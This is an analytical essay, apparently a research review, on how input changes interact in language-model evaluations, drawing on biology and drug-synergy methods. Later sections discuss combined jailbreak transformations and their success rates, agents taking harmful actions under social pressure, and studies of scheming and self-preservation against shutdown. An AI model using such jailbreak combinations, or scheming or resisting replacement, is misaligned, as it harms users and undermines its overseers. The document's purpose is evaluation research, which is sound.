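With only two switches, finding a scale on which the effects add is therefore weak evidence that the changes act independently. *Estimating directional epistasis* warns against searching for such a scale after the fact, because units have a meaning. Fitness, for example, is essentially multiplicative, so biologists have a reason to take its logarithm once but not twice. The test is more informative with more switches, because the same scale has to make the effects add for every pair in every setting.

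### One curve behind many interactions

Biologists speak of global epistasis when a single curve accounts for the interactions in a landscape. Husain and Murugan (2019), in *Physical constraints on epistasis*, describe it as an additive trait that passes through one nonlinear function g:

f(x) = g(a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)

For example, mutations may have additive effects on a protein's folding energy, while the protein's stability depends nonlinearly on that energy. An experimenter who measures only stability will find interactions between the mutations.

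A language model could behave similarly. Suppose three input changes each lower the log-odds of a correct answer by 2, from a starting value of 4. Accuracy is then 98.2% with no changes, 88.1% with one, 50.0% with two and 11.9% with all three. Although the effects on the log-odds are exactly additive, each pair has a contrast of −28 accuracy points when the third change is absent, and the three-way interaction is +28 points.

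Global interactions can be strong, but they follow a pattern. When effects are small, the contrast for switches i and j is proportional to aᵢaⱼ, so twenty numbers determine the relative sizes of all 190 pair interactions. If g only rises, each switch's effect has the same sign in every setting, and the landscape has a single peak. A curve that rises and then falls can produce sign changes. In Husain and Murugan's simulations, landscapes had fewer peaks the closer their interactions came to the aᵢaⱼ pattern.

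Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, propose a way to separate a global curve from specific interactions. They add up each mutation's average effect to predict a score for every genotype, then plot the measured scores against the predictions. A global curve bends the whole cloud of points, while specific interactions scatter the points around the curve. They fit the curve, transform the scores to remove it, and calculate the interactions from the transformed scores.

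In a simulation with five additive mutations, a fairly mild saturation curve produced false interactions among as many as four of them. When the simulated landscape also contained real interactions, undoing the curve raised the R² between estimated and true terms from 0.242 to 0.928.

Sailer and Harms then reanalysed seven measured landscapes with five or six mutations and found that five had curved scales. In a landscape of antibiotic resistance, the correction almost eliminated two large pair interactions and changed the sign of six of 27 interaction terms. However, interactions among three or more mutations remained significant in all seven landscapes and accounted for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation, or 12.7% on average. Earlier studies had reported such interactions in these landscapes, so the average may be higher than the share in a typical landscape.

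The result also depends on how flexible the curve is. Sailer and Harms point out that a complicated enough polynomial would fit all the variation and leave no interactions. They recommend the simplest curve that fits the data without fitting the noise.

A curve that looks like a measurement artifact can come from real interactions. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, simulated twelve mutations with additive effects and four pair interactions. When they plotted the scores against an additive prediction, the points bent as if the measuring instrument had reached its limit. A researcher who corrected for the bend would have hidden the four interactions and distorted the single effects.

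Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) argue in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* that most studies have overestimated epistasis because researchers ignored global curves and measured everything relative to one reference sequence, which lets noise in a few scores spread into many interaction terms. Dupic and colleagues reply that most of the original analyses had fitted all the scores by least squares, which gives the same landscape with or without a reference sequence. They also note that many of the landscapes measure binding energy, which should be additive without any correction. In their own antibody data, correcting for a global curve changed the highest order of interaction in the best model by at most one.

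Their advice applies to model evaluations too. A tester should have some reason to expect a curve, check whether a particular pair of changes causes it, and check whether correcting for it makes the description simpler. Accuracy can't go above 100% or below zero, which is a reason to expect a curve near either end. But GPT-5.2's GSM8K scores needed no such correction, since adding effects in percentage points already described them well.

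### Small pushes against a threshold

Marking an answer as right or wrong is an extreme case of a global curve, because the score stays flat until the margin crosses a threshold. Suppose a model's margin in favor of the correct answer is 1, and each of two changes reduces it by 0.6. The margin is 0.4 with either change alone and −0.2 with both, so the model passes both single tests and fails the combined one. The pass/fail scores therefore have a contrast of −1, although the margins have a contrast of zero.

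Relabelling the pass/fail scores cannot remove this contrast, because three of the four scores are the same. The tester has to measure the margin itself. Smaller reductions in the margin can even look like higher-order interactions. If four changes each reduce the margin by 0.3, the model passes with any three of them and fails only with all four.

Duan and colleagues built VLTest to look for joint failures in models that take an image and a text. Each test has four matched versions of an input: the original, one with a changed image, one with a changed text, and one with both changed. To change the image, VLTest encodes it as a 32 × 32 grid of "visual words" from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192. It then replaces the 15 most frequent words with others from the vocabulary, ranging from close matches to very different ones, and turns the grid back into an image. To change the text, it generates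 paraphrases, substitutes individual words and keeps the results closest to the original.

Encoding and decoding can alter an image even if nothing in the grid changes. All four versions use images that have gone through this process, so its side effects can't be mistaken for an effect of the intended edit. The program starts only from inputs that the model answers correctly and tests each change alone before it tests any combination.

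Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, then judges every suspected joint failure. It first checks whether each edited input keeps the original answer, without access to the tested model's response, and then whether that response was correct. Of 110,152 suspected joint failures, 77.5% passed all the checks. People who reviewed a sample of these agreed with the judge in 89.5% to 94.6% of cases, depending on the task.

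For failures where the researchers could measure the margin, they used it to predict the result of the combined change:

predicted margin = margin with image change + margin with text change − original margin

In the invented example, this gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so the separate effects are enough to explain the failure. A failure counted as an interaction if the prediction was positive, which was true of 16.5% of failures. The share was 14% to 16% for matching captions to images and for answering questions about images, and 21% to 23% for judging whether a statement about two images was true.

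The interaction contrast of the margins was also positive in more than half of the failures on every task and model, so the two changes together usually did slightly less damage than the sum of their separate effects. This happened even though a sample of only joint failures should, if anything, favour pairs whose effects reinforce each other.

This is good evidence that thresholds produce most joint failures in these models, but the exact percentage depends on the scale. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a log-odds margin of 4, and either change alone lowers it to 1.5. Adding the two drops predicts a margin of −1, so a failure under both changes counts as additive. In probabilities, either change lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer from 98.2% to 81.8%. Adding those two losses predicts 65.3%, which is still a pass, so the same failure would count as an interaction.

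The margin test also covered only six older models, each trained for one task. The 84,768 failures came from no more than 600 starting inputs, so they are far from independent. Duan and colleagues also ran VLTest on four general-purpose models and found 112 to 250 joint failures per 1,000 combined tests, but they did not test those models' margins.

A joint failure that comes from a threshold is just as serious for the user, who still gets a wrong answer to a valid question. But a tester could have used the margins from the two single tests to predict most of the failures that VLTest found, even though the model passed both tests.

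### Scoring rules that miss correct answers

A grading program can create an interaction between two prompt changes even when the model always chooses the right answer. Suppose the program accepts a multiple-choice response only if it begins with the correct letter, B. The original prompt tells the model to reply with a letter and also ends with the label "Answer:". If a tester removes either cue, the other still leads the model to begin with "B". If the tester removes both, the model writes "The correct option is B", and the program marks it wrong. The model chose B for all four versions of the prompt, but its score drops only when both cues are missing.

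Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rules like this. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates, which GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing the original prompts. The templates varied in the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the way the answer was requested.

The researchers marked the answers in two ways. The first method was rule-based. For multiple-choice questions, it picked the option the model gave the highest probability. For two of the other benchmarks, it extracted the answer from the text and compared it with the reference answer. In the second method, the researchers gave another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the reference answer and the response, and asked whether the response matched the reference answer in meaning.

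The difference was largest for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the rule-based method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, it averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (The text also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

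Model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under two templates. Each row compares the same models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Rule-based scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
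| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the mathematics benchmark, a careful rule can do as well as a judge. The scoring program simplifies expressions and checks whether two formulas are equivalent, so it accepts a correct answer in many forms. On GPQA, rankings changed a lot between templates even with a judge.

Hua and colleagues compared whole templates and did not calculate interactions between the templates' features. Their results do limit how large those interactions can be, because the squared Walsh coefficients add up to the variance of the scores. If the scores for all combinations of a set of features had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, no interaction coefficient could exceed 0.5 points, and no pair's average interaction contrast could exceed 2 points. Interactions in average accuracy would then be too small to matter for most purposes.

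Results on single questions were less stable than the averages. Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The share was 14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA. A question counts even if only one of its twelve results differs, so a typical template change may alter the result less often than this. Because people marked the answers, a rigid scoring program can't have caused the changes.

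Later work still treats prompt sensitivity as a property of the models themselves. To explain this sensitivity, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats a model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates how a function's output changes after a small change in its input. Qin and colleagues found large changes in the log-odds that 50 models gave to the correct answer, without matching any text. This avoids the problem of badly extracted answers but may not fully answer the objection, because a template that leads a model to begin its response with "The correct option is" also lowers the probability of an immediate "B", even if the model goes on to choose B.

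Model judges are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two responses was better. Under two equivalent versions of the judging instructions, GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response on eight of ten questions and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. This task is probably harder than the one Hua and colleagues gave their judge, which had a reference answer to compare with. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, average accuracies hardly changed. But the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores was 2.0 points when it judged itself and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged it.

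If a judge's errors differ between conditions, they can look like an interaction. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on MT-Bench, the judge's scores were 0.37 above human scores on clean prompts, 0.03 below after rewriting, 0.32 below with typos, and 0.03 below with both. The judge's errors therefore have an interaction contrast of about +0.7, while the average interaction that the study reports for this benchmark is −0.03.

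Each of these differences comes from just 24 responses, so the contrast has a standard error of about 0.5 and may well be zero. But the check is too small to show that the judge's errors are smaller than the interactions the researchers wanted to measure.

On the benchmarks with fixed answers, Liu and colleagues limited responses to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it. If altered problems led a model to write longer explanations, the limit may have cut off some correct answers.

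### Noise that looks like complex interaction

Random errors in scores also look like interactions, and mostly like interactions among many switches. Suppose the measured score of each combination is its true score plus an independent error ε(x) with variance σ². The error in the Walsh coefficient for a set S of switches is then

2⁻ⁿ Σₓ ε(x) ∏_{i∈S} (−1)^{xᵢ}

The product is always +1 or −1, so it doesn't change the variance of any term. There are 2ⁿ terms, and the factor in front contributes 2⁻²ⁿ to the variance, which makes the variance of the coefficient

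2⁻²ⁿ × 2ⁿ × σ² = σ²/2ⁿ

This is the same for every set S, whatever its size, so the total noise at each order depends only on how many coefficients that order has. The table shows how this noise is distributed across orders with ten switches.

| Switches in the interaction | Number of coefficients | Share of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 45 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 4 to 6 | 672 | 65.7% |
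| 7 to 10 | 176 | 17.2% |

Landscapes of purely random scores have the same distribution on average, so a single set of measurements can't distinguish pure noise from extreme ruggedness.

Modest noise can make an additive landscape look rugged. Suppose each of ten changes moves accuracy by exactly 3 points, and the tester measures each combination on a fresh sample of 250 questions. At an accuracy of about 80%, each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. The real effects have a variance of 22.5, and the errors add 6.4, nearly all of which appears in the interaction terms. About 22% of the measured variance will seem to come from interactions, almost all of it from interactions among three or more changes.

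Biologists have the same problem. *How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, cites work by Song and Zhang showing that errors in fitness estimates make landscapes look more rugged than they are. The review also mentions that measuring too few variants tends to have the opposite effect, smoothing out the peaks.

The basic remedy is to repeat the measurements. If a tester measures every combination twice, with independent errors, the product of the two estimates of a coefficient equals the true squared coefficient on average. Adding these products within each order gives an unbiased estimate of the variance that order contributes.

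*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, uses a simpler version of this check. It compares the effect of rewording the prompts with the chance variation from rerunning the original ones. When the researchers changed only the instructions for scoring how constructive a review was, the new scores had rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.74 with the old ones. Scoring again with the original instructions gave about the same correlations, so these figures don't show substantial sensitivity to wording.

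How a tester should repeat a measurement depends on the claim. Running the same questions again shows whether a result recurs on those questions. A model that always gives the same output for the same input will pass this test, but its average interaction may differ on other questions. To check that, the tester has to compare separate sets of questions.

Another approach is to discard the high-order terms, where most of the noise is. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* describes an experiment whose two runs agreed with an R² of 0.86. Two analysis methods indicated that interactions among up to three mutations were real and that higher-order ones were noise. Removing this noise raised the R² between the runs to 0.98.

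This kind of filtering is risky for rare joint failures. Suppose a model passes every combination of ten changes except one. Every Walsh coefficient beyond the overall average then has a magnitude of 1/1,024, whatever its order. A single real failure therefore has the same effect on the coefficients as a measurement error in one score, and a filter that removes high-order terms will remove most of both. Evaluators can tell them apart only by running the failing combination again.

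### Perturbations that alter the task

An edit can also lower a score by removing information needed for the answer. Suppose a mathematics problem states a price twice. Garbling either mention leaves the problem solvable, but garbling both makes it unsolvable, which looks like a joint failure of the model. Conversely, if the price appears only once and one edit deletes it, a second edit can't make the problem any harder to solve, so the two edits look antagonistic.

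Liu and colleagues had two people compare each edited prompt with the original, and a third settled disagreements. Many edited prompts had lost some of their content. The checks also covered lower typo rates and prompts with both changes.

| Edited prompts | Share that kept their content |
|---|---|
| Second-language rewriting, eight versions | 60.0% to 73.3% |
| Typos, lowest rate | 88.3% |
| Typos, middle rate | 76.7% |
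| Typos, highest rate | 63.3% |
| Both, lowest typo rate | 91.7% |
| Both, middle typo rate | 79.2% |
| Both, highest typo rate | 70.8% |

Adding typos can't restore information that rewriting has removed, so the high figures for prompts with both changes must come from differences between the samples or the annotators' judgments. The researchers checked the combined changes on versions of only 12 original prompts, and the separate changes on versions of 45. These rates therefore can't show how much of any interaction comes from lost content.

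With images and text, counting every changed output as a failure also exaggerates how much worse combined changes are than single ones, because it overstates failures most for the combination. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, 86.5% of the unfiltered image edits and 78.8% of the text edits left the correct answer unchanged. The researchers filtered out many of the others before testing, but such a count would still have overstated failures by 9% to 16% for image edits, 15% to 30% for text edits, and 20% to 33% for both together.

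The natural test is to keep only the questions whose correct answer is the same in all four versions and recalculate the interaction, which Liu and colleagues suggest for future work. However, the edits that pass this check are likely to be milder than average, and a model may respond differently to them. An automated check can also make mistakes. Duan and colleagues note that their judge was given the reference answers, which may have made it too likely to label an edit as preserving them.

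### Failures that recur and effects that change sign

Noise can't explain a failure that recurs whenever the tester repeats the input. For GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Duan and colleagues ran every input in a suspected joint failure five more times. They counted the failure only if the model was wrong at least three times on the combined input and right at least three times on the original and on each single change. Between 122 and 194 of every 1,000 combined tests met this standard. The judge had also confirmed that the edits preserved the answer and had accepted correct answers that were worded differently, so scoring rules and altered tasks are unlikely to explain more than a small part of these failures.

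Many of these failures may still result from additive pushes across a threshold, but there is no way to know how many without the models' margins. Even if they do, a tester who sees only passes and fails can't predict the combined failure from the single tests.

Effects that change sign are hard to explain by scale, because no change of unit can remove them. For example, negative background text made Gemma more cautious in some prompt formats and less cautious in others. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three formats and found that accuracy moved in the same direction at both steps in only a third of them. The choice of unit can't explain this either, because the result depends only on which scores are higher. Their scoring method might explain it, because they marked answers by matching the start of the output. Marking those outputs again with a judge would show how much of the ruggedness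 remains.

Sign changes in averages are still not conclusive, because thresholds can produce them when a change helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose a benchmark has two kinds of question in equal numbers, and the model starts with a margin of 1 on every question. The first change lowers the margin by 2 on one kind and raises it by 2 on the other. The second change lowers it by 2 on both kinds. Accuracy is 100% with no changes, 50% with the first, 0% with the second and 50% with both. The first change therefore lowers accuracy by 50 points on its own but raises it by 50 points when the second is present, even though the effects on the margin are additive on every question.

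A repeatable sign change in the margin on a single question would be more conclusive evidence. Additive effects can't produce one through a rising curve, a threshold or averaging. If both edits also preserve the answer and the margin doesn't depend on how the model words its response, the interaction comes from the model.

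## Whether safety failures interact more strongly: combined jailbreaks and combined pressures

Most of the evidence concerns accuracy. Safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, could be more rugged, because attackers choose combinations of input changes for their effect, whereas typos and odd formatting usually occur together by accident. Refusal also depends on a threshold, which can create interactions in refusal rates even when the underlying effects add. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models and found that changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) affected a model's willingness to refuse more consistently than its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

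A jailbreak changes a prompt so that a model complies with a request it should refuse. The correct response is still a refusal, so the change is a perturbation like any other. The scores below are rates of harmful responses or actions, so a higher score is worse.

### All pairs of twelve transformations

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 prompt transformations, alone and in all 132 ordered pairs, on 520 harmful requests sent to three older models. Another model judged an attack successful if the response was unsafe and did what the original request asked.

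| Success rate of single transformations (%) | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 63.1 | 69.9 | 46.6 |
| Average of the other eleven | 7.3 | 9.8 | 3.4 |

A pair counted as a successful combination if both transformations remained recognizable in the final prompt and the pair succeeded more often than either one alone. Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both conditions, depending on the model. The successful pairs differed between models, and none consistently outperformed both of its transformations across all three models.

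The first test removed many pairs because some transformations, when applied first, often left no recognizable trace of the second. For each model, the researchers excluded every pair for which both transformations remained recognizable in fewer requests than for the median pair. About half the pairs therefore could not count as successes, whatever their effect on the model. About 10% to 28% of the remaining pairs passed.

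The second test passed any pair whose success rate was higher than that of its better part, with no allowance for chance. On DeepSeek, the median pair kept both parts on 134 requests, and a success rate of 15% measured on that many requests has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Some pairs may therefore have passed by chance, which would also help explain why the passing pairs differed between models. The comparison is also uneven, because a pair's rate came only from requests on which it kept both parts, while the rates for single parts came from all 520.

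Some of the antagonism is less likely to be due to luck. One transformation almost never worked alone. When the researchers paired it with four others, both parts survived on 338 requests on average, but the pairs succeeded only 0.76% of the time. The better part of each pair had succeeded about 5% of the time alone, averaged over the three models, so adding the weak transformation apparently cancelled most of the other part's effect.

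The direction of a combined effect can also depend on the model. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), adding harmless examples to prompts that also contained harmful ones made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B less likely to comply with a harmful request, but may have made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to comply.

### What counts as synergy

A pair is synergistic if it succeeds more often than it would if its parts didn't interact. Pharmacologists judge drug combinations similarly. They use a null model to calculate the expected effect from the effects of the separate drugs, and call the combination synergistic if the measured effect is larger, as *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* explains.

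Bugnot and colleagues' second test uses the simplest null model, the best single agent, which expects a pair to do only as well as its better part. Another common model is independent action, also called Bliss independence, which gives each part its own separate chance of working. *Review of Predicting Synergistic Drug Combinations* gives the formula:

E = E₁ + E₂ − E₁E₂

On DeepSeek, two of the transformations succeeded 16.3% and 14.4% of the time. To count as synergistic, their combination must exceed 16.3% under the first model and 28.4% under independent action (0.163 + 0.144 − 0.163 × 0.144). A combined rate of 22% would therefore be synergistic under the first model but antagonistic under independent action.

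Both models can be read as assumptions about which requests each part succeeds on. In the next table, the pair is expected to succeed on every request where at least one part succeeds alone.

| Requests on which the two parts succeed | Expected rate for the pair (%) |
|---|---|
| The weaker part succeeds only where the stronger one does | 16.3 |
| Success with one is unrelated to success with the other | 28.4 |
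| The two never succeed on the same request | 30.7 |

Some requests are easier to get past a model's safeguards than others, so two transformations will tend to succeed on the same ones. The most reasonable expectation therefore lies between the first two rows. A tester who has the result for every request can count those on which at least one part succeeded instead of guessing. A request on which the pair succeeds but neither part does alone is a joint failure of the model.

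A third null model, Loewe additivity, treats two drugs as different amounts of the same drug. According to *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, Loewe additivity was meant for drugs with the same target, and independent action for drugs with different targets. Most prompt transformations have no dose, which makes Loewe additivity hard to apply. But two transformations that work for the same reason may act like a larger dose of one. If a model stops refusing only above some threshold, doubling the dose could have a far larger effect than independent action predicts, and this would still not count as an interaction under Loewe additivity.

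Researchers at a 1992 meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed to avoid this ambiguity by naming the model whenever they claim synergy, as in "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy". *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) reviews that agreement. Naming the model would also make jailbreak results easier to compare. Bugnot and colleagues found that 5% to 14% of pairs did better than the better part alone. The share with Bliss synergy can't be larger, because Bliss's model, independent action, never predicts a rate below the better part's.

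### Searching for combinations and drawing them at random

Two papers seem to disagree about whether combining more transformations makes jailbreaks more successful. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) found that success generally rose with the number of transformations among 10,460 combinations produced by an automated search. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) found that random combinations did about as well on average as single transformations.

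The two results measure different things. The search favoured combinations that had already worked and based new ones on them, so its longer combinations were not a random sample of long combinations. The upward trend therefore doesn't show that adding a part to an arbitrary prompt makes an attack more likely to succeed. Random sampling comes closer to measuring that effect.

The random experiment also shows how different an average is from a maximum. When Huang allowed 25 random combinations per request, at least one succeeded on 84% to 91% of requests. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 8% chance of success. At least one of 25 attempts then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.92²⁵, or 88%, without any combination being better than its parts. (The real average was probably higher than 8%, because repeated attempts help less on the hardest requests.)

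Picking the highest-scoring pair from a table similarly inflates its apparent success rate. If all 132 pairs had a true success rate of 10% and a tester measured each on 134 requests, the highest measured rate would be about 17%. This selection effect makes high success rates from automated attacks weak evidence of synergy or of a rugged landscape, though they are still a serious security problem. The results from 2024 and 2026 are compatible if most combinations do no better than their parts, a few do better, and a search is good at finding those few.

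### When the order of edits matters

In the usual landscape, twelve switches have 66 pairs. Bugnot and colleagues tested 132, running each pair in both orders because the second transformation acts on text that the first has already changed. Here are some invented success rates for two transformations, A and B.

| Transformations applied | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 10 |
| B | 12 |
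| A, then B | 25 |
| B, then A | 6 |

The interaction contrast is 25 − 10 − 12 + 1 = +4 if A comes first and 6 − 10 − 12 + 1 = −15 if B comes first. A cube of switches has only one corner where both are on, so it cannot represent both results. The Walsh coefficients and peak counts that biologists use also require a single score at that corner.

In the experiment, the order of the transformations in a pair affected whether both were kept. When one particular transformation came first, most pairs kept both on none of the 520 requests. Pairs generally did worse when the strongest transformation came first than when it came second. When it came second, the pair often had a higher success rate than the other transformation alone, but still a lower one than the strongest transformation alone.

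If the tool that rewrites the prompt drops one of the two changes, the prompt is still labelled "both on". Any apparent antagonism then comes from the tool and may have nothing to do with the target model. Requiring both changes to be recognizable avoids most of these cases, although the classifiers that checked for both changes were right only about 92% of the time.

A tester can fix the order, for example by always adding typos last. This restores the cube, but the results hold only for that order. The tester can also run both orders, calculate the interaction from their average, and report the difference between them separately. In the invented example, the average contrast is −5.5 and the difference between the orders is 19 points.

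Running every order is practical only for small groups of transformations. Twelve transformations give 4,096 combinations, but about 1.3 billion sequences if order matters and each can appear at most once.

### Social pressure and system prompts

Experiments on agents, which are models that act through software tools, usually avoid the problem of order because each factor has its own place in the prompt. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete of these experiments, *Lumen-bench*. They wrote 108 harmful workplace requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process, and gave them to 30 models in five languages. Each request came with one of five sentences of social pressure or with none, and the system prompt either told the model to refuse unethical requests or omitted that instruction. They tested every combination, 194,400 trials in all, and measured how often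 models took the harmful action.

| Added pressure | Harmful actions with the ethical instruction (%) | Without it (%) | Effect of the pressure, with then without | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 12.27 | – | – |
| What colleagues do | 1.74 | 10.68 | −0.61, then −1.59 | −0.98 |
| Urgency | 2.49 | 14.03 | +0.14, then +1.76 | +1.62 |
| Authority | 3.04 | 14.76 | +0.69, then +2.49 | +1.80 |
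| Earlier cooperation | 3.14 | 15.02 | +0.79, then +2.75 | +1.96 |
| Prior approval | 3.79 | 15.10 | +1.44, then +2.83 | +1.39 |

None of the effects changes sign. Four of the pressures raise the rate under both system prompts, and an appeal to what colleagues do lowers it under both. The separate effects of the system prompt and the pressures account for 99% of the variance among the twelve rates, so this landscape is as smooth as the smoothest biological one that Szendro and colleagues analysed.

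But most of that 99% comes from leaving out the ethical instruction, which raised the rate by 11 points on average. Interactions make up about 19% of the variance that remains after removing this effect. Their direction also depends on whether increases are measured in points or relative to the starting rate. A claim of prior approval adds more points when the instruction is missing, but the relative increase is larger when the instruction is present (61%, compared with 23% without it).

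The researchers also calculated 40 contrasts between pressure and language, comparing each of the other four languages with English. The contrasts ranged from −0.59 to +1.82 points, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Each contrast is an average over the 30 models, including three that never took a harmful action and so contributed zero. These averages are a poor guide to any one model. For example, with the ethical instruction, Llama-3.1-8B took the harmful action on 1.2% of English requests and 40.2% of Hindi ones.

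Liu and colleagues found average interactions of 0.1 to 3.2 points for accuracy on three benchmarks, similar in size to the contrasts here. The comparison is limited because harmful actions were much rarer than wrong answers, but these averages don't suggest that safety behaviour is more rugged than accuracy.

### Goals and threats of replacement

Two factors can also interact because either is enough on its own. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. In these, a threat of replacement alone led models to take harmful actions, and a conflict between a model's goal and its company's new direction was enough to make models leak confidential documents. If an agent misbehaves whenever at least one factor is present, the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A joint failure has the opposite sign. When either factor is enough, testing one at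 a time will find the problem.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment on scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with its task. One switch gave the agent an explicit long-term goal, such as ensuring its continued deployment. The other added pressure, such as a warning that the agent would lose its position if it failed. The table shows the scheming rates across the older models tested.

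| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term goal | 22% to 32% | 2 to 8 points higher |
| Long-term goal | 74% to 81% | Little higher than with the goal alone |

The goal has by far the larger effect, and pressure adds little once the goal is there. In accuracy-style points this is mild antagonism. If pressure added nothing at all to the goal, the contrast would be between −2 and −8 points. Independent action would predict much the same result. Suppose the rate is 27% with neither factor, 32% with pressure and 78% with the goal. The chance of not scheming is then 0.22 × 0.68 / 0.73 with both, so the expected rate is 79.5%, only 1.5 points above the goal alone. (Dividing by 0.73 prevents the formula from counting the 27% twice.)

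Two features of the design make the exact rates unreliable. First, the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a long-term goal and a light hint, which favours scenarios where the goal matters. Second, their test of the automated monitor was weak. On trajectories that people had labelled, the monitor flagged all the scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83.0%. Those figures are consistent only if it flagged every trajectory in the sample, including the 17% that people judged not to be scheming. Some of the scheming it reported in the condition with neither factor may therefore be false alarms.

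Other changes had different effects on different models. With a light hint about how to pursue the goal, Qwen3-8B schemed 99% of the time, up from 81% with the goal alone, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 76% to 63%. Telling the agents that someone was monitoring their actions raised scheming by about 5 percentage points in three closed models. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether expected oversight makes misbehaviour more or less common. The disagreement could mean that oversight interacts with other features of the prompt, but the studies also used different models and tasks.

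### Lowering one pressure at a time

Zhang and colleagues' own experiment covers eight pressures and 15 models, several of them from late 2026. In each scenario, a simulated person asks an agent to take a step that will harm the agent's prospects. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report its own faulty dose checks, and the report will get it shut down. They started with all eight pressures high in 12 scenarios and then lowered each one separately, running about 500 episodes per condition. They counted how often an agent showed self-preservation and the required step didn't happen.

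With every pressure high, this happened in 24% of episodes. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode lowered the rate by 12 points, and each of the other seven changes lowered it by 4 to 8 points. The eight reductions add up to 57 points, so if the effects were additive, the rate with all the pressures low would be −33%.

A negative rate is impossible, but the calculation is also very sensitive to error because the 24% enters all eight differences. If the episodes were independent, the predicted −33% would have a standard error of about 14 points. The data are therefore fairly good evidence against additivity in percentage points, but they are not evidence of complicated interactions, because simple models can avoid the negative rate. If each change removes a fixed proportion of the failures, the predicted rate with all eight pressures low is about 1%, and adding effects in log-odds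 gives nearly the same figure.

The effect of removing a pressure seems to depend on the reason that agents gave for the failure. When the threat of deletion was removed, agents cited their own fate in 3% of episodes instead of 10%, but still cited the task in 12%. Four other changes reduced the task-related cases by 6, 6, 6 and 4 points. Those reductions also add up to more than the total available, at 22 points out of 12, so these failures may often need several pressures at once.

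Results for single models are harder to interpret. Removing the threat of deletion lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's rate by 39 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate barely changed whichever pressure the researchers lowered. Gemini may be insensitive to all eight pressures, or any one of several may be enough to sustain its rate, so that lowering one has little effect while the others remain high.

The choice of score can even reverse an effect. In one variant, the step happened automatically unless the agent blocked it, rather than only if the agent acted. Agents then showed self-preservation about 6 points more often, mostly by objecting, but prevented the step 8 points less often. A tester who read only the conversations would probably have concluded that the change made things worse.

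The researchers didn't run the condition with all eight pressures low, which would take about 500 more episodes. A rate near 1% would suggest that lowering each pressure cuts the rate by roughly the same proportion whatever the levels of the others. A rate near 10% would mean that the reductions overlap much more, so lowering a second or third pressure achieves little once the first is low.

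## How many tests are needed to estimate averages and predict untested combinations

The number of tests an evaluation needs depends on whether the tester wants to estimate a model's average score over all combinations of changes or predict its scores on untested combinations. Interactions between changes do not necessarily increase the number of tests needed to estimate the average, but they largely determine how many are needed for prediction.

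### Sampling an average

Suppose each test picks a question and a combination of switches at random and records whether the model passes. The share of passes is then an unbiased estimate of the average accuracy. If the true average is p and the tester runs m tests, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/m)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2 points for 400 tests, 1 point for 1,600 and 0.4 points for 10,000. The formula doesn't include the number of switches or their interactions, so estimating an average over the million combinations of twenty switches takes no more tests than estimating one over four combinations with the same precision.

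The same formula applies if the tester draws each combination about as often as ordinary users produce it, which keeps heavily altered prompts from dominating the average.

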